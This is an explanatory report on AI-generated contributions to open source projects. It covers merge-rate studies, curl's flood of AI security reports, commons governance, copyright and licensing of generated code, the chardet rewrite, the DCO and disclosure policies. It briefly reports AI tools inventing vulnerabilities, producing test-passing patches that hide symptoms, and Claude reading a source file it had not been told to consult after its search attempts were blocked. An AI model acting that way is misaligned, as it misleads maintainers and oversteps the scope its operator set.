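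The study used Bayesian structural time series, a method that projects a weekly figure forward from its usual level and variation before an event. The estimated effect is the difference between the projection and what happened. The study fitted the model to data from 2023 and 2024 and treated the whole of 2025, when complaints about AI contributions became common, as the event.

| Pull requests in 2025, compared with the projection | Number submitted | Share merged |
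|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| People with more than one contribution to the project | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| People with only one | +5.84% | −18.18% |

The increase came to about 520 extra pull requests a week across the sample. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of them, so they can't explain much of the growth. The figures do imply that maintainers merged only about 41% of these contributors' work, when they would otherwise have merged about half. In the example where a merged patch saves two hours, that drop would mean that reviewing the queue takes slightly more time than it saves, instead of breaking even. Where a patch saves three hours, the queue would still be well worth reviewing.

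Pull requests can increase without more outsiders contributing. Kibana, a data-visualisation tool from the company Elastic, received an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That rise of 181 is about a third as large as the estimated excess for all 294 projects. The study doesn't separate employees from outsiders, so some of the growth may come from paid developers whose colleagues review their work.

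The merge figures are also inconsistent. Given how many pull requests each group sent, the falls for the two groups would imply an overall fall of nearly 4%, yet the estimate for everyone is about 1%. This can happen because the model projected each series separately, but it makes small differences hard to trust.

Afroz and colleagues could not tell who had used AI, and they had no comparison group unaffected by agents. Anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's general growth, could have produced the same pattern. They checked the method by using a false event date of January 2024. This produced no false effect for pull requests but did produce one for issues, so their issue results (8% fewer issues, with a smaller share completed) are weak evidence. The data also end before the agents of 2026 and do not measure how long reviews took.

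### How often maintainers merge agents' work

Studies that look directly at agents' pull requests find high merge rates. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates, for each of five agents, the chance that a project merges one of its pull requests. Claude had the highest, at 84.3%, followed by Codex at 73.5%. Both are far above the break-even rates in the example.

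However, such figures are weak evidence about strangers' submissions, because they also include changes from maintainers' own agents, which maintainers will usually merge. The study also covers only agents, so it can't show whether people would have done better on the same tasks. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. Maintainers rarely merged them, but the sample includes only pull requests they had already judged to be bad.

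A pull request may also have been merged without anyone looking at it closely. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), more than half of agents' pull requests went through without review early in the period it covers. By February 2026 this had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the rate of about 14% for people's. Agents' pull requests still had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month. Maintainers may have found them easier to check, or the changes may have been simpler, or the reviews more superficial.

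METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to accept them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues whose solutions are graded by running tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed. The maintainers also said whether the main problem was that the change didn't work, broke other code or was poorly written.

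The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the same problem. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how more than 20 open source developers wrote tasks based on their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would merge. In the version described by Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets one issue and works alone. Its patch must then pass tests the agent hasn't seen and meet the maintainer's requirements on matters such as style and whether the change breaks anything else.

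In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score on the first version of FrontierCode, 29.3%, while GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The versions differ, so the scores don't give an exact rate of improvement.

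The share of agent patches that a project can merge could be higher or lower than 49.1%. The benchmark's tasks are meant to be hard, and an ordinary bug fix may be much easier. But a maintainer also chose every task, so the benchmark leaves out patches for features that nobody wants and bugs that don't exist. The result is good evidence that an agent can now often produce mergeable code when someone gives it a sensible task, but a maintainer who receives a stranger's patch still has to find out whether the task was sensible.

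### One maintainer's better experience

In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), Miguel de Icaza estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. SwiftTerm, his seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, attracted poor AI work at first. He looked through other people's copies of the code and found patches that hid a symptom without fixing its cause. In one copy, somebody had apparently used an agent on all of SwiftTerm's open issues. None of those fixes was worth merging, and nobody submitted them.

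Over the past year the fixes have improved from plain wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". Open source developers used to answer complaints with "patches welcome", knowing that few users would ever write one. One maintainer now gets detailed pull requests from people who would once have filed a bug report. He values these even when the code needs work, because each one shows that a real user had a problem and cared enough to look for a solution.

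De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review a patch before he reads it line by line. He says they find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He passes their findings on to the contributor, or repairs the patch himself if it fixes a serious bug and the contributor has disappeared. If an AI review let the maintainer in the example above reject a bad patch in ten minutes instead of thirty, the break-even rate would fall from 25% to 10%.

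That saving depends on how good the AI review is. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs", and only 48% of the 229 open source practitioners they surveyed said they were likely to use AI reviewers as a first filter. False alarms also take time to check, and de Icaza pays for the models himself.

He also argues that strict rules do harm that maintainers don't see. He offered Godot a small fix that his team already used in production, and disclosed that AI had helped. Godot rejected it under its rules, and a study of its review queue would count that as time saved. But his team has 60 to 80 such improvements, and agents make it easy to keep them in a private copy, so Godot's other users don't get them.

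This is one maintainer's account of one library, and he gives neither his merge rate nor his hours. Some people still paste his comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces, and he says even an occasional encounter like this can fill a maintainer with rage. He accepts that his approach would be hard to extend to a project the size of Godot, where a few core maintainers are already overstretched.

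### curl: from invented reports to too many real ones

The best-known case of AI overloading maintainers involves security reports. Daniel Stenberg's curl team began paying for them in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, Stenberg wrote when he closed it. For years, over 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities.

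Then people began sending in reports of flaws that a model had made up. Stenberg, whose user name is bagder, collected examples in *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, with plausible titles such as "Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling". The team has to investigate such reports because curl runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. In May 2025 he started asking every reporter about AI use and banning anyone who sent slop. He had not yet seen one valid report made with AI's help, according to a post quoted by Willison. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July, slop made up about 20% of submissions and only about 5% of the year's reports had proved genuine.

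The countermeasures did little. Corbet reported that people admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming worked only to some degree. curl's bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026. By then AI was also producing useful work. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish news story that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

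Stenberg blamed bounty payments for much of the problem. Submissions dropped sharply after he ended them, but he had also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so either change could have caused the drop. Money does not fully explain the problem, because other open source programmes that paid bounties, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, saw little or no increase while curl's reports soared, according to HackerOne's figures. Stenberg said curl had not yet had a problem with AI-generated pull requests.

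GitHub's reporting system worked poorly for the team, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without offering rewards. The reports became much better around the same time. By April, Stenberg was spending hours a day on them and called many "really good" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a good report could describe something other than a vulnerability. In one week, the team confirmed one of seven reports as a vulnerability, while others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*).

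The number of reports kept rising. On one day in May, 18 arrived, as many as over two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Later that month, Stenberg put the average at more than one a day, double the 2025 rate. His wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) described immediate relief. The reports had displaced other work, and the team used the time to review waiting pull requests and work on neglected parts of the code. No paying customer objected, and none of the companies that rely on curl bought a support contract to get help during the break.

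In October, Stenberg tried to correct people who still told him to ignore the slop. He wrote that invented reports had been practically gone since spring, and that the harder problem was "high volume, high quality". AI had played a part in all of the hundreds of reports from recent months. They were too long, often hundreds of lines, but they were usually accurate and often included a program that triggered the fault.

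In September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. It was curl's first vulnerability rated "high" since 2023, and Stenberg praised the report. In November the scanner sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg is considering whether to stay in the scheme if the findings remain this trivial.

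41 of 45 is excellent accuracy, but a correct security report doesn't save a maintainer hours as a correct patch can. She still has to fix the bug and, if it is a vulnerability, write an advisory. Some of the scanner's reports came with a nearly perfect patch, but more often the team had to write the fix. Better models therefore made curl safer for its users but made its maintainers' lives harder, and an acceptance rate can't measure both effects.

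Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work without reducing it.

### Reviewers' time as a commons

When contributors gain from a submission but someone else has to check it, they predictably submit too much. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares this to the "tragedy of the commons" described by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Each herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all the profit from it, while the damage to the grass falls on everyone, so herders keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time, and contributors add pull requests to improve their profiles or collect bounties.

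*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from 15 discussions on Reddit and Hacker News and sorted the complaints into three groups: friction in review, declining quality, and the problem's causes and consequences. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. One reviewer complained that contributors were "literally just using you to do their job". The researchers chose discussions in which people used the phrase "AI slop", so the posts are evidence of what annoys developers but not of how common the annoyance is.

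Hardin's herders have no way to agree on limits. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real communities that shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, and found that many had looked after them for generations. They did it with rules they made and enforced themselves, without selling the resource off or leaving control to the state. Ostrom identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements had in common. Baltes and colleagues turn each into advice for software projects:

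| Ostrom's principle | Advice for a project |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | State what evidence a submission needs before anyone reviews it |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Ask more of a change to login code than of a documentation fix |
| Collective choice | Let contributors and reviewers set the requirements together |
| Monitoring | Show the evidence beside the code, and check that a new test fails without the fix |
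| Graduated sanctions | Return incomplete work first, and restrict people who keep breaking the rules |
| Conflict resolution | Let reviewers ask for a walkthrough, and let contributors appeal |
| Recognised right to organise | Get code hosts and employers to support the project's rules |
| Nested governance | Take causes outside the project to toolmakers, companies and schools |

The comparison with a pasture works best for channels that have to stay open. Different people ran the same AI tools on the Linux kernel and reported the same bugs to its security list, until Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". The comparison fits pull requests less well, because a maintainer can close one unread. Maintainers choose whether to spend time on outside contributions, and a project can stop doing so, as tldraw did.

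Ostrom's solution also relied on people who would need the same pasture next year. Someone who wants one merged patch for a CV has no such stake and takes no part in setting the rules. Regular contributors have one, and they sent about 95% of the extra pull requests in the 294 projects. Shared rules may therefore work well for most of the extra pull requests but badly for the drive-by submissions that maintainers complain about most.

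Rules also take effort to run. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 73% of respondents said they were likely to tighten automated checks and 71% to close suspicious submissions without review. Only 34% expected to bring in more people to help sort submissions. Busy maintainers choose measures that take little time, even if some of those measures also drive away newcomers.

Stenberg says curl's recent reports aren't slop, because they describe real problems. Baltes and colleagues reply that the padding in them is slop, because it adds work without helping anyone judge the finding. A rule against padding at least takes little effort to follow, and curl already asks reporters who use AI to explain the problem in their own words.

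### What would settle the question

None of these studies measured the hours that maintainers spent on agents' work and the hours it saved them. Baltes and colleagues want projects to track review effort, rework and post-merge defects before and after changing their rules. They also want projects that use AI to filter submissions to count the good ones it wrongly rejects. Godot's refusal of de Icaza's fix suggests that projects with bans should also count the good contributions they turn away.

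Researchers would then have to compare agents' and people's pull requests under similar conditions. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compares them within the same repositories, using only those with at least ten pull requests from each group. It also repeats the analysis on the size of each pull request, which the author sets before review begins. If review appears to affect that size, the comparison is flawed.

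A study of the burden on maintainers should also separate outsiders from a project's own developers, who may account for most agent activity. In an experiment, a large project could send a random half of its outside pull requests through an AI review first, record the minutes that maintainers spend on each half, and follow the merged changes for a year. Maintainers could note beforehand whether they would ever have made each change themselves, and how long it would take them with their own agent.

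If outside patches, including the rejected ones, took maintainers less time than that, the burden argument would fail for that project. If they took more, accepting them would make sense only to help users who would otherwise go without the fix, or to gain contributors who might stay.

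## May generated code be contributed under an open source licence?

A useful patch can still cause trouble if the project has no right to distribute it. Suppose an agent writes the entire fix for the photo-sorting program, including a 40-line function that converts accented file names. If the function repeats code from another program, that program's owner may object. If the function is new, it may belong to nobody, because US copyright law protects only the work of human authors. If the project uses the DCO, somebody must also certify that they have the right to submit the function, perhaps without knowing where it came from.

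Copying and lack of ownership are separate problems, though people often confuse them. A project can freely use code that nobody owns, but it can't enforce its licence on that code. Copied code has an owner whose terms the project may be unable to meet.

### Does the code copy someone else's?

Coding models learn statistical patterns from existing code. Their output is usually new, but they can also repeat passages from their training data. Red Hat, a major contributor to Linux, accepts in *AI-assisted development and open source* that these passages are sometimes long enough to matter. It says that the substantiated complaints about GitHub's Copilot typically involved people who had deliberately prompted it to repeat known code, and that it has seen no credible evidence that widely used tools repeat training data systematically. Red Hat doesn't say how often repetition occurs, and it acknowledges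 a commercial interest in AI's success.

A group of programmers is suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot. Their complaint includes examples of "essentially verbatim" copies of their own code, as Judge Miller recounts in the appeals court's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). In 2024 the trial judge found that they hadn't identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work," according to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a near copy may differ from the original only in a comment or a variable name. An ordinary infringement claim doesn't require an identical copy. US courts ask whether the later work's author had access to the earlier work and whether the protected parts are substantially similar.

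This makes it hard to measure how often models copy. A count of exact matches would miss a copied function with renamed variables and include short loops that any programmer might write, which copyright doesn't protect. Maintainers need to know how often an agent working on an ordinary issue repeats something original enough for copyright to protect, and neither Red Hat's argument nor the programmers' examples show that.

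The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack, tells contributors to turn on any feature that flags or blocks output resembling public code. Such a feature can catch obvious copies, but it can't detect code from a private repository and may miss passages the model has reworded.

### Does anyone own the code?

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that copyright doesn't cover purely AI-generated material, or material whose expression a person didn't sufficiently control. It found that prompts alone didn't give a person enough control over the systems then generally available. Authors who use AI as an aid keep the copyright in their own work, even if the finished piece contains generated material. The Office wants to decide cases in between individually.

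If a user whose program is crashing asks a model how the file reader handles accents and then writes the fix herself, she owns the fix. If she gives the issue to an agent and submits its output unchanged, probably nobody owns the result. If she rewrites half of that output, she probably owns the half she rewrote.

Copyright protects how a programmer expresses something, not what the code does, so even a fix written by hand may contain little that anyone can own. Red Hat points out that source files have always mixed protected and unprotected material, and that open source licences apply only to the protected parts.

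The courts have so far ruled on the easiest case. Stephen Thaler listed his AI system as the sole author of a picture and conceded that no person had contributed anything creative. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that an AI can't be an author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026*. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* explains that the decision left open how much a person has to contribute.

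Jason Allen's case may clarify whether someone who uses an AI tool can claim authorship of its output. Allen used the image generator Midjourney extensively to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and he wants a federal court to overturn the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The court had not ruled when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the dispute in July 2026. Developers who write long, detailed instructions for coding agents could make a similar claim to authorship.

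### Copyleft without an owner

A copyleft licence such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone change and share a program if they pass on their version under the same terms. Developers can impose that condition because copying the program without permission would infringe their copyright. If nobody owns the copyright in a piece of code, anyone can copy it without accepting the condition.

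Suppose the photo-sorting program is under the GPL and an agent wrote the 40-line function alone. A company that copies the whole program into a closed product still has to follow the GPL, because people wrote the rest. If it copies only the function, it can probably ignore the licence. This hardly matters for one function, but if agents had written most of the program, the company could take those parts and replace the others. To enforce the licence, the developers would have to show that the company had copied something a person wrote, which could be difficult years later without good records.

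Businesses face the same uncertainty about their own software. Some now document what their engineers contribute and rely more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. An open source project can keep similar records, but it can't protect published code as a trade secret.

Projects with permissive licences have less to lose if generated code can't be copyrighted, because these licences require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Godot uses such a licence, yet in the forum thread *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase*, one of its maintainers opposes generated code partly to avoid "poisoning" the codebase with material that turns out not to be copyrightable. "Poisoning" overstates the danger, since adding unowned code doesn't take away anyone's rights in the code around it, though it does make it harder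 to say what the licence covers.

Red Hat advises projects to leave existing licence notices alone when they add generated code to a file. If AI generated the whole file, a copyright notice may be inappropriate until people have contributed enough themselves. For an entirely generated repository, Red Hat suggests a licence with almost no conditions, such as the Unlicense. Developers can reconsider that choice once people have added to the code. This advice is not much help to a project that wants copyleft from the start.

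### The chardet rewrite

Agents can also weaken copyleft by rewriting code that people do own. The best-known example is chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding and has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a copyleft licence intended for libraries. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, wanted it in Python's standard library, but the licence ruled that out. In 2021 he wrote that he would change the licence if he could.

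On 2 March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence, after rewriting it with Claude in five days. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) described it as a drop-in replacement with the same name and public interface, 41 times faster than version 6.

According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to relicense chardet. He argued that their rewrite was not a clean-room one because they had had "ample exposure" to the original. In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies a program and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the code builds a new program from that specification. Pilgrim added that using "a fancy code generator" gave the maintainers no extra rights.

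Blanchard replied that a clean room is one way to ensure new code is independent, but that the law doesn't require it. He compared versions using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. Versions 6 and 7 had an average similarity of 0.04%, and no pair of files exceeded 1.30%. Most earlier pairs of consecutive releases averaged above 80%.

A low average similarity doesn't prove that a version is independent of earlier code. Blanchard found an average similarity of only 3.3% between versions 5.2 and 6, because he had added so much new material. But some files were up to 80% similar, and he accepts that version 6 was still a derivative of the LGPL code. Version 7 has both a low average and a low maximum similarity, which is good evidence that little of the old text survived.

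Corbet points out that a program can be derived from another without sharing its text. If a model had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity score would have been low, but most people would still have considered the result derived. Blanchard's comparison of the designs is therefore a better answer than the score. The old versions ran many detectors side by side, each with its own confidence score, while version 7 passes the text through 12 stages that gradually eliminate encodings. He also found similar techniques in encoding detectors that other developers had built independently, including one for Firefox.

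Blanchard originally said that he had started the rewrite "with no access to the old source tree", but Simon Willison noticed that Claude had read some of the old code. Blanchard later published a log of the sessions. On the first day, he had blocked Claude's attempts to search his copy of the old project. He had then told it to consult three old files that he says are almost entirely his own work. Two days after the new detection engine was finished, Claude also read the old version's main detector file without being told to. By his count, Blanchard had written 510 of that file's 567 lines.

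Claude had also learned about chardet in training. It could describe the old design in detail without looking anything up, though it left out several components and made up some names. Blanchard accepts that the process only approximated a clean room.

Richard Fontana, a co-author of LGPLv3, saw no basis for requiring version 7 to be released under the LGPL. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one. The published evidence gives Blanchard the stronger legal case, but he ran the tests himself and no court has ruled on a rewrite like this.

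Even if the rewrite is legal, it may harm copyleft. SourceHut cites it as an example of people using language models to avoid copyleft obligations, against the interests of open source authors. Blanchard agrees that AI has made such rewrites easy enough to disrupt copyleft. But he argues that the legal route is old and that open source developers used it themselves to reimplement Unix. Corbet expects more people to try such rewrites if the licence change stands. He also thinks the practice could threaten every kind of software licence, since a model can rewrite closed software too.

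Blanchard may also not own the rewrite, version 7, if Claude wrote it without enough human control. He then couldn't enforce even the MIT licence's requirement to keep the notice. He has since moved the library to 0BSD, which places no conditions on users, and says this avoids the question. The project's later release notes credit the rewrite to "Dan Blanchard via Claude" (chardet (2026)).

### The DCO and an agent's patch

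The chardet dispute is about what a maintainer may do with his own project's history. An outside contributor who submits an agent's work to a project that uses the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) must certify where the work came from. Suppose she gave the agent the text of the issue, and the agent wrote the whole fix, which she submitted unchanged. She can sign off honestly only if at least one of the certificate's three grounds applies.

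She could say that the contribution was "created in whole or in part by me", but that claim is weak if she only passed on the issue. "In part" would probably cover her if she had designed the solution or rewritten a few lines of the fix. She must also have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. She needs no one's permission if nobody owns the code, but her statement is false if it copies code under incompatible terms, and this ground makes no exception for an honest mistake.

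Alternatively, she could say that the contribution builds on earlier open source work. This fits the existing photo-sorting program, whose licence she knows. But the certificate again refers to modifications created at least partly by the signer. If the new function came from something in the training data, that would be earlier work too, and she would need to know its licence. She has to certify this only to the best of her knowledge, but she may know nothing about the source.

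The remaining ground is that another person certified the change and gave it directly to the signer. The operator can't use this ground for her agent's code because an agent is not a person. A maintainer who passes on the operator's signed patch can use it, but the maintainer's statement is then only as reliable as the operator's.

Taken literally, the DCO is a poor fit for a patch that an agent wrote alone. It fits much better if the operator rewrites three lines of the 40-line function, even though she still knows nothing about the origin of the other 37. The difficulty is more how she can know that she has the right to submit the code than whether she created it.

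### Red Hat's answer and its limits

Red Hat argues that projects can keep using the DCO for AI-assisted code. The certificate has never required every line to be a person's own creative expression, and contributors have always signed off on routine material that nobody could copyright. Red Hat sees its real purpose as making someone responsible. The contributor believes she has the right to submit the code, and maintainers can expect her to have taken reasonable care. If she discloses the use of AI, reviews the output and checks it for similar code where possible, she can honestly sign. *The DCO Debate* (2026), a post in the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, also concludes that the DCO still works if people remain accountable.

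Opponents can accept most of this and still refuse to sign, because their concern is the source of the code. Someone who copies a function from a website knows that she copied it and can look up the licence, whereas someone who accepts one from a model usually doesn't know whether it is a copy. Red Hat replies that cautious companies once had unfounded fears about copied code hidden in ordinary open source contributions. But human contributors generally knew when they were copying, so their good record is only weak evidence about models.

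The two sides may also be considering different risks. Suppose one generated change in 1,000 contained a protected passage. A contributor who signed off on a single change would have good reason to believe her statement was true, but a project that merged 10,000 such changes could expect about ten to contain protected passages. Red Hat's argument works well for the contributor, while a project for which even one infringing passage would be very expensive could reasonably refuse all generated changes.

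Large changes also make it harder to take reasonable care. A member of the technical committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code. Yang and colleagues recount that more than 80 developers then petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. A contributor can search for the origins of a 40-line function by hand, but for 19,000 lines she would have to rely almost entirely on automated checks.

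### Who has to do the checking

According to RedMonk, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) is becoming the main legal mechanism for dealing with generated code. QEMU and the Linux Foundation draw opposite conclusions from the certificate. QEMU refuses generated code, as NetBSD normally does, whereas the Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation make contributors responsible for establishing that they may submit it.

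The OpenInfra Foundation's policy, which it last revised on 25 September 2026, explains what that responsibility involves. Contributors have to:

- read the tool's terms, because some vendors may keep rights in the output;
- make sure that any material owned by someone else has a compatible licence, or get the owner's permission;
- sign off on the entire change, including the generated parts.

The OpenInfra Foundation considers public-domain code compatible with every open source licence, so it doesn't matter to the foundation whether a generated patch has an owner. It encourages contributors to use open source models trained on compatibly licensed material, but doesn't require it. Such a model reduces the risk of breaching a licence but doesn't remove it, because most open source licences require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and notice, and a model that repeats the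 code may leave them out.

OpenInfra rejects submissions from autonomous agents if no accountable person can be identified. It makes an exception for well-documented automated processes, such as those that update translations, as long as a person or team takes responsibility for them.

Under a policy like OpenInfra's, it is clear who should have checked the code. But the policy can't provide a reliable way to check it, and if that person misses something, the project is still distributing somebody else's work. An individual volunteer also probably couldn't pay for a lawsuit or a large clean-up. The main benefit of such a policy is that projects don't have to turn away contributors who can explain where their code came from or who use AI only for routine changes.

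Projects can also limit the size of generated changes, as Bonzini proposed for QEMU. A short change usually contains less material that copyright could cover. Line count is only a rough guide, though, because five lines of an unusual algorithm may be more distinctive than 50 lines of routine setup.

### Lawsuits that could change the policies

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the programmers who sued over Copilot. They had relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. The judges agreed that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury, but held that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The court declined to consider the programmers' argument about the use of their code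 as training input because they had forfeited it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as a win for programmers. Its article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) describes the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a narrow law. The decision makes one kind of claim against toolmakers much harder, but it doesn't establish that a contributor may submit a near copy of someone's function. By then, the programmers' complaint no longer included a claim for ordinary copyright infringement. It contained only the claim the court rejected and two claims for breach of contract, and the contract claims remain in the lawsuit.

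A court in Manhattan will soon consider whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission. The case combines lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which argue that training is fair use, a US defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). An appeals court, the Third Circuit, has ruled against a defunct legal research company in a dispute over Westlaw's content. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in pending AI lawsuits (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

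A ruling against OpenAI on training would strengthen the ethical case for refusing generated code. It wouldn't by itself make the accent fix an infringement, because copying a work to train a model is a different act from repeating it in a patch. For the same reason, a ruling for OpenAI wouldn't protect a contributor whose patch contained a copy.

A ruling on the output itself would do more to change projects' policies. If a court held that generated code infringes whenever a model learned from similar code, and that projects are liable for distributing it, many projects that now accept AI help would probably stop accepting it. If the court held that generated code infringes only when it is substantially similar to the protected parts of a particular work, QEMU and NetBSD would have less reason to refuse all generated code. A victory for Allen would let developers who direct an agent closely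 claim copyright in some of its code and apply a copyleft licence to it. But open source projects distribute their code worldwide, and none of these decisions would bind courts outside the United States.

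## Does disclosure help, and do contributors comply?

In Hora and colleagues' sample, 137 of the 281 policies require disclosure. Disclosure would help a project if a court ruled that one model's code infringed copyright, because the project could find any such code it had merged only if contributors had recorded which model they used. Disclosure can also help reviewers decide how closely to examine a change, and it lets a project gather statistics on how its contributors use AI.

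### Where the label goes and what it contains

Before reviewing the accent fix, a reviewer needs to know how much of it an agent wrote, but she has little use for the model's version number. A developer who traces the code years later, after a court ruling, needs the model's name, so the record has to last. The commit message is a safer place for it than the pull request description, because Git stores the message with the code, while the description stays on the code host and may not be carried over if the project moves to another host.

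Most projects seem to want disclosure mainly for review. Of the 105 locations that the policies name for disclosure, 64.7% are the pull request description, 26.7% are the commit message, and most of the rest are issue descriptions. At least 32 of the policies that require disclosure don't say where to put it, since 105 mentions can come from at most 105 policies.

The policies agree even less on what contributors must disclose. Of the 122 requirements that Hora and colleagues counted, 46% were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 32.8% for the name of the tool, 13% for the extent of use and 7.4% for the model version. Some policies are also vague about how much AI use requires disclosure. Contributors to Actual Budget, a personal finance program, need to disclose AI use only if AI produced a "significant portion" of their work. Godot's developers define substantial code by its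 size, complexity and risk, and presume that anything under 15 lines is trivial.

Suppose the user who fixed the photo-sorting program had instead used Claude Code to fix a bug in one of three other projects. She would have to label the change differently in each:

| Project | What she would have to do |
|---|---|
| RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust | Add `Assisted-by: Claude Code: claude-sonnet-4-6` to the commit message, and state the tool and the extent of its use there and in the pull request |
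| Apache Kafka, a system for streaming data | Add `Co-Authored-By`, `Generated-by` or a similar line to the commit message, naming the tool |
| Requests, a Python library for web requests | Remove any line that names a model as co-author, and take full ownership of the code |

A co-author line would satisfy Kafka's rule but break those of Requests and RustPython, which both forbid it. An `Assisted-by` line might satisfy all three, because Requests' rule refers only to co-author tags. But a contributor would have to read all three policies closely to find that out.

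### Three-level scales

A few projects ask contributors to choose from three levels of AI involvement. PicoClaw's levels are "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" (an AI draft that the contributor changed significantly) and "mostly human-written", which covers both contributors who took suggestions from AI and those who didn't use it at all.

Kornia, a computer vision library, separates those two groups. Its levels are "human-written" (no AI involved), "AI-assisted" (including autocomplete, refactoring and drafts) and "AI-generated" (an agent produced most of the code or the pull request). A contributor who accepted one autocomplete suggestion would therefore choose "mostly human-written" at PicoClaw and "AI-assisted" at Kornia. The Kornia project acknowledges in its policy that the line between assisted and generated work is fuzzy, and promises not to punish anyone for choosing the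 wrong label between the two.

These scales take seconds to fill in and give a reviewer more information than a yes-or-no answer. But researchers can't combine answers from different projects, because similar labels cover different work.

### The Linux kernel's dispute over "Assisted-by"

Kernel developers were unsure how to handle disclosure before they had a rule. In November 2025, Jeff Layton said he had used Claude Code for the first version of a patch but didn't know whether he needed to credit it, or how, according to the mailing-list thread *LLM disclosure* (Corbet, 2025). Neil Brown's understanding was that someone who could fully explain and defend a change didn't need to credit the tool, just as they wouldn't need to credit a text editor.

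The rule that followed required an `Assisted-by` line with the agent's name and the model version. The documentation gave an example crediting Claude and warned that leaving the line out "may impede the acceptance of your work". Jori Koolstra read this and named the model in some clean-up patches, which he says set off the dispute of July 2026.

Christian Brauner (2026) complained in *coding-assistants* on 1 July that the kernel's history had begun to work "a bit like a free advertising platform" for AI companies. He wanted to drop disclosure completely, since most people outside the core group ignored the rule. As a compromise, he proposed `Assisted-by: LLM`, which would still alert reviewers.

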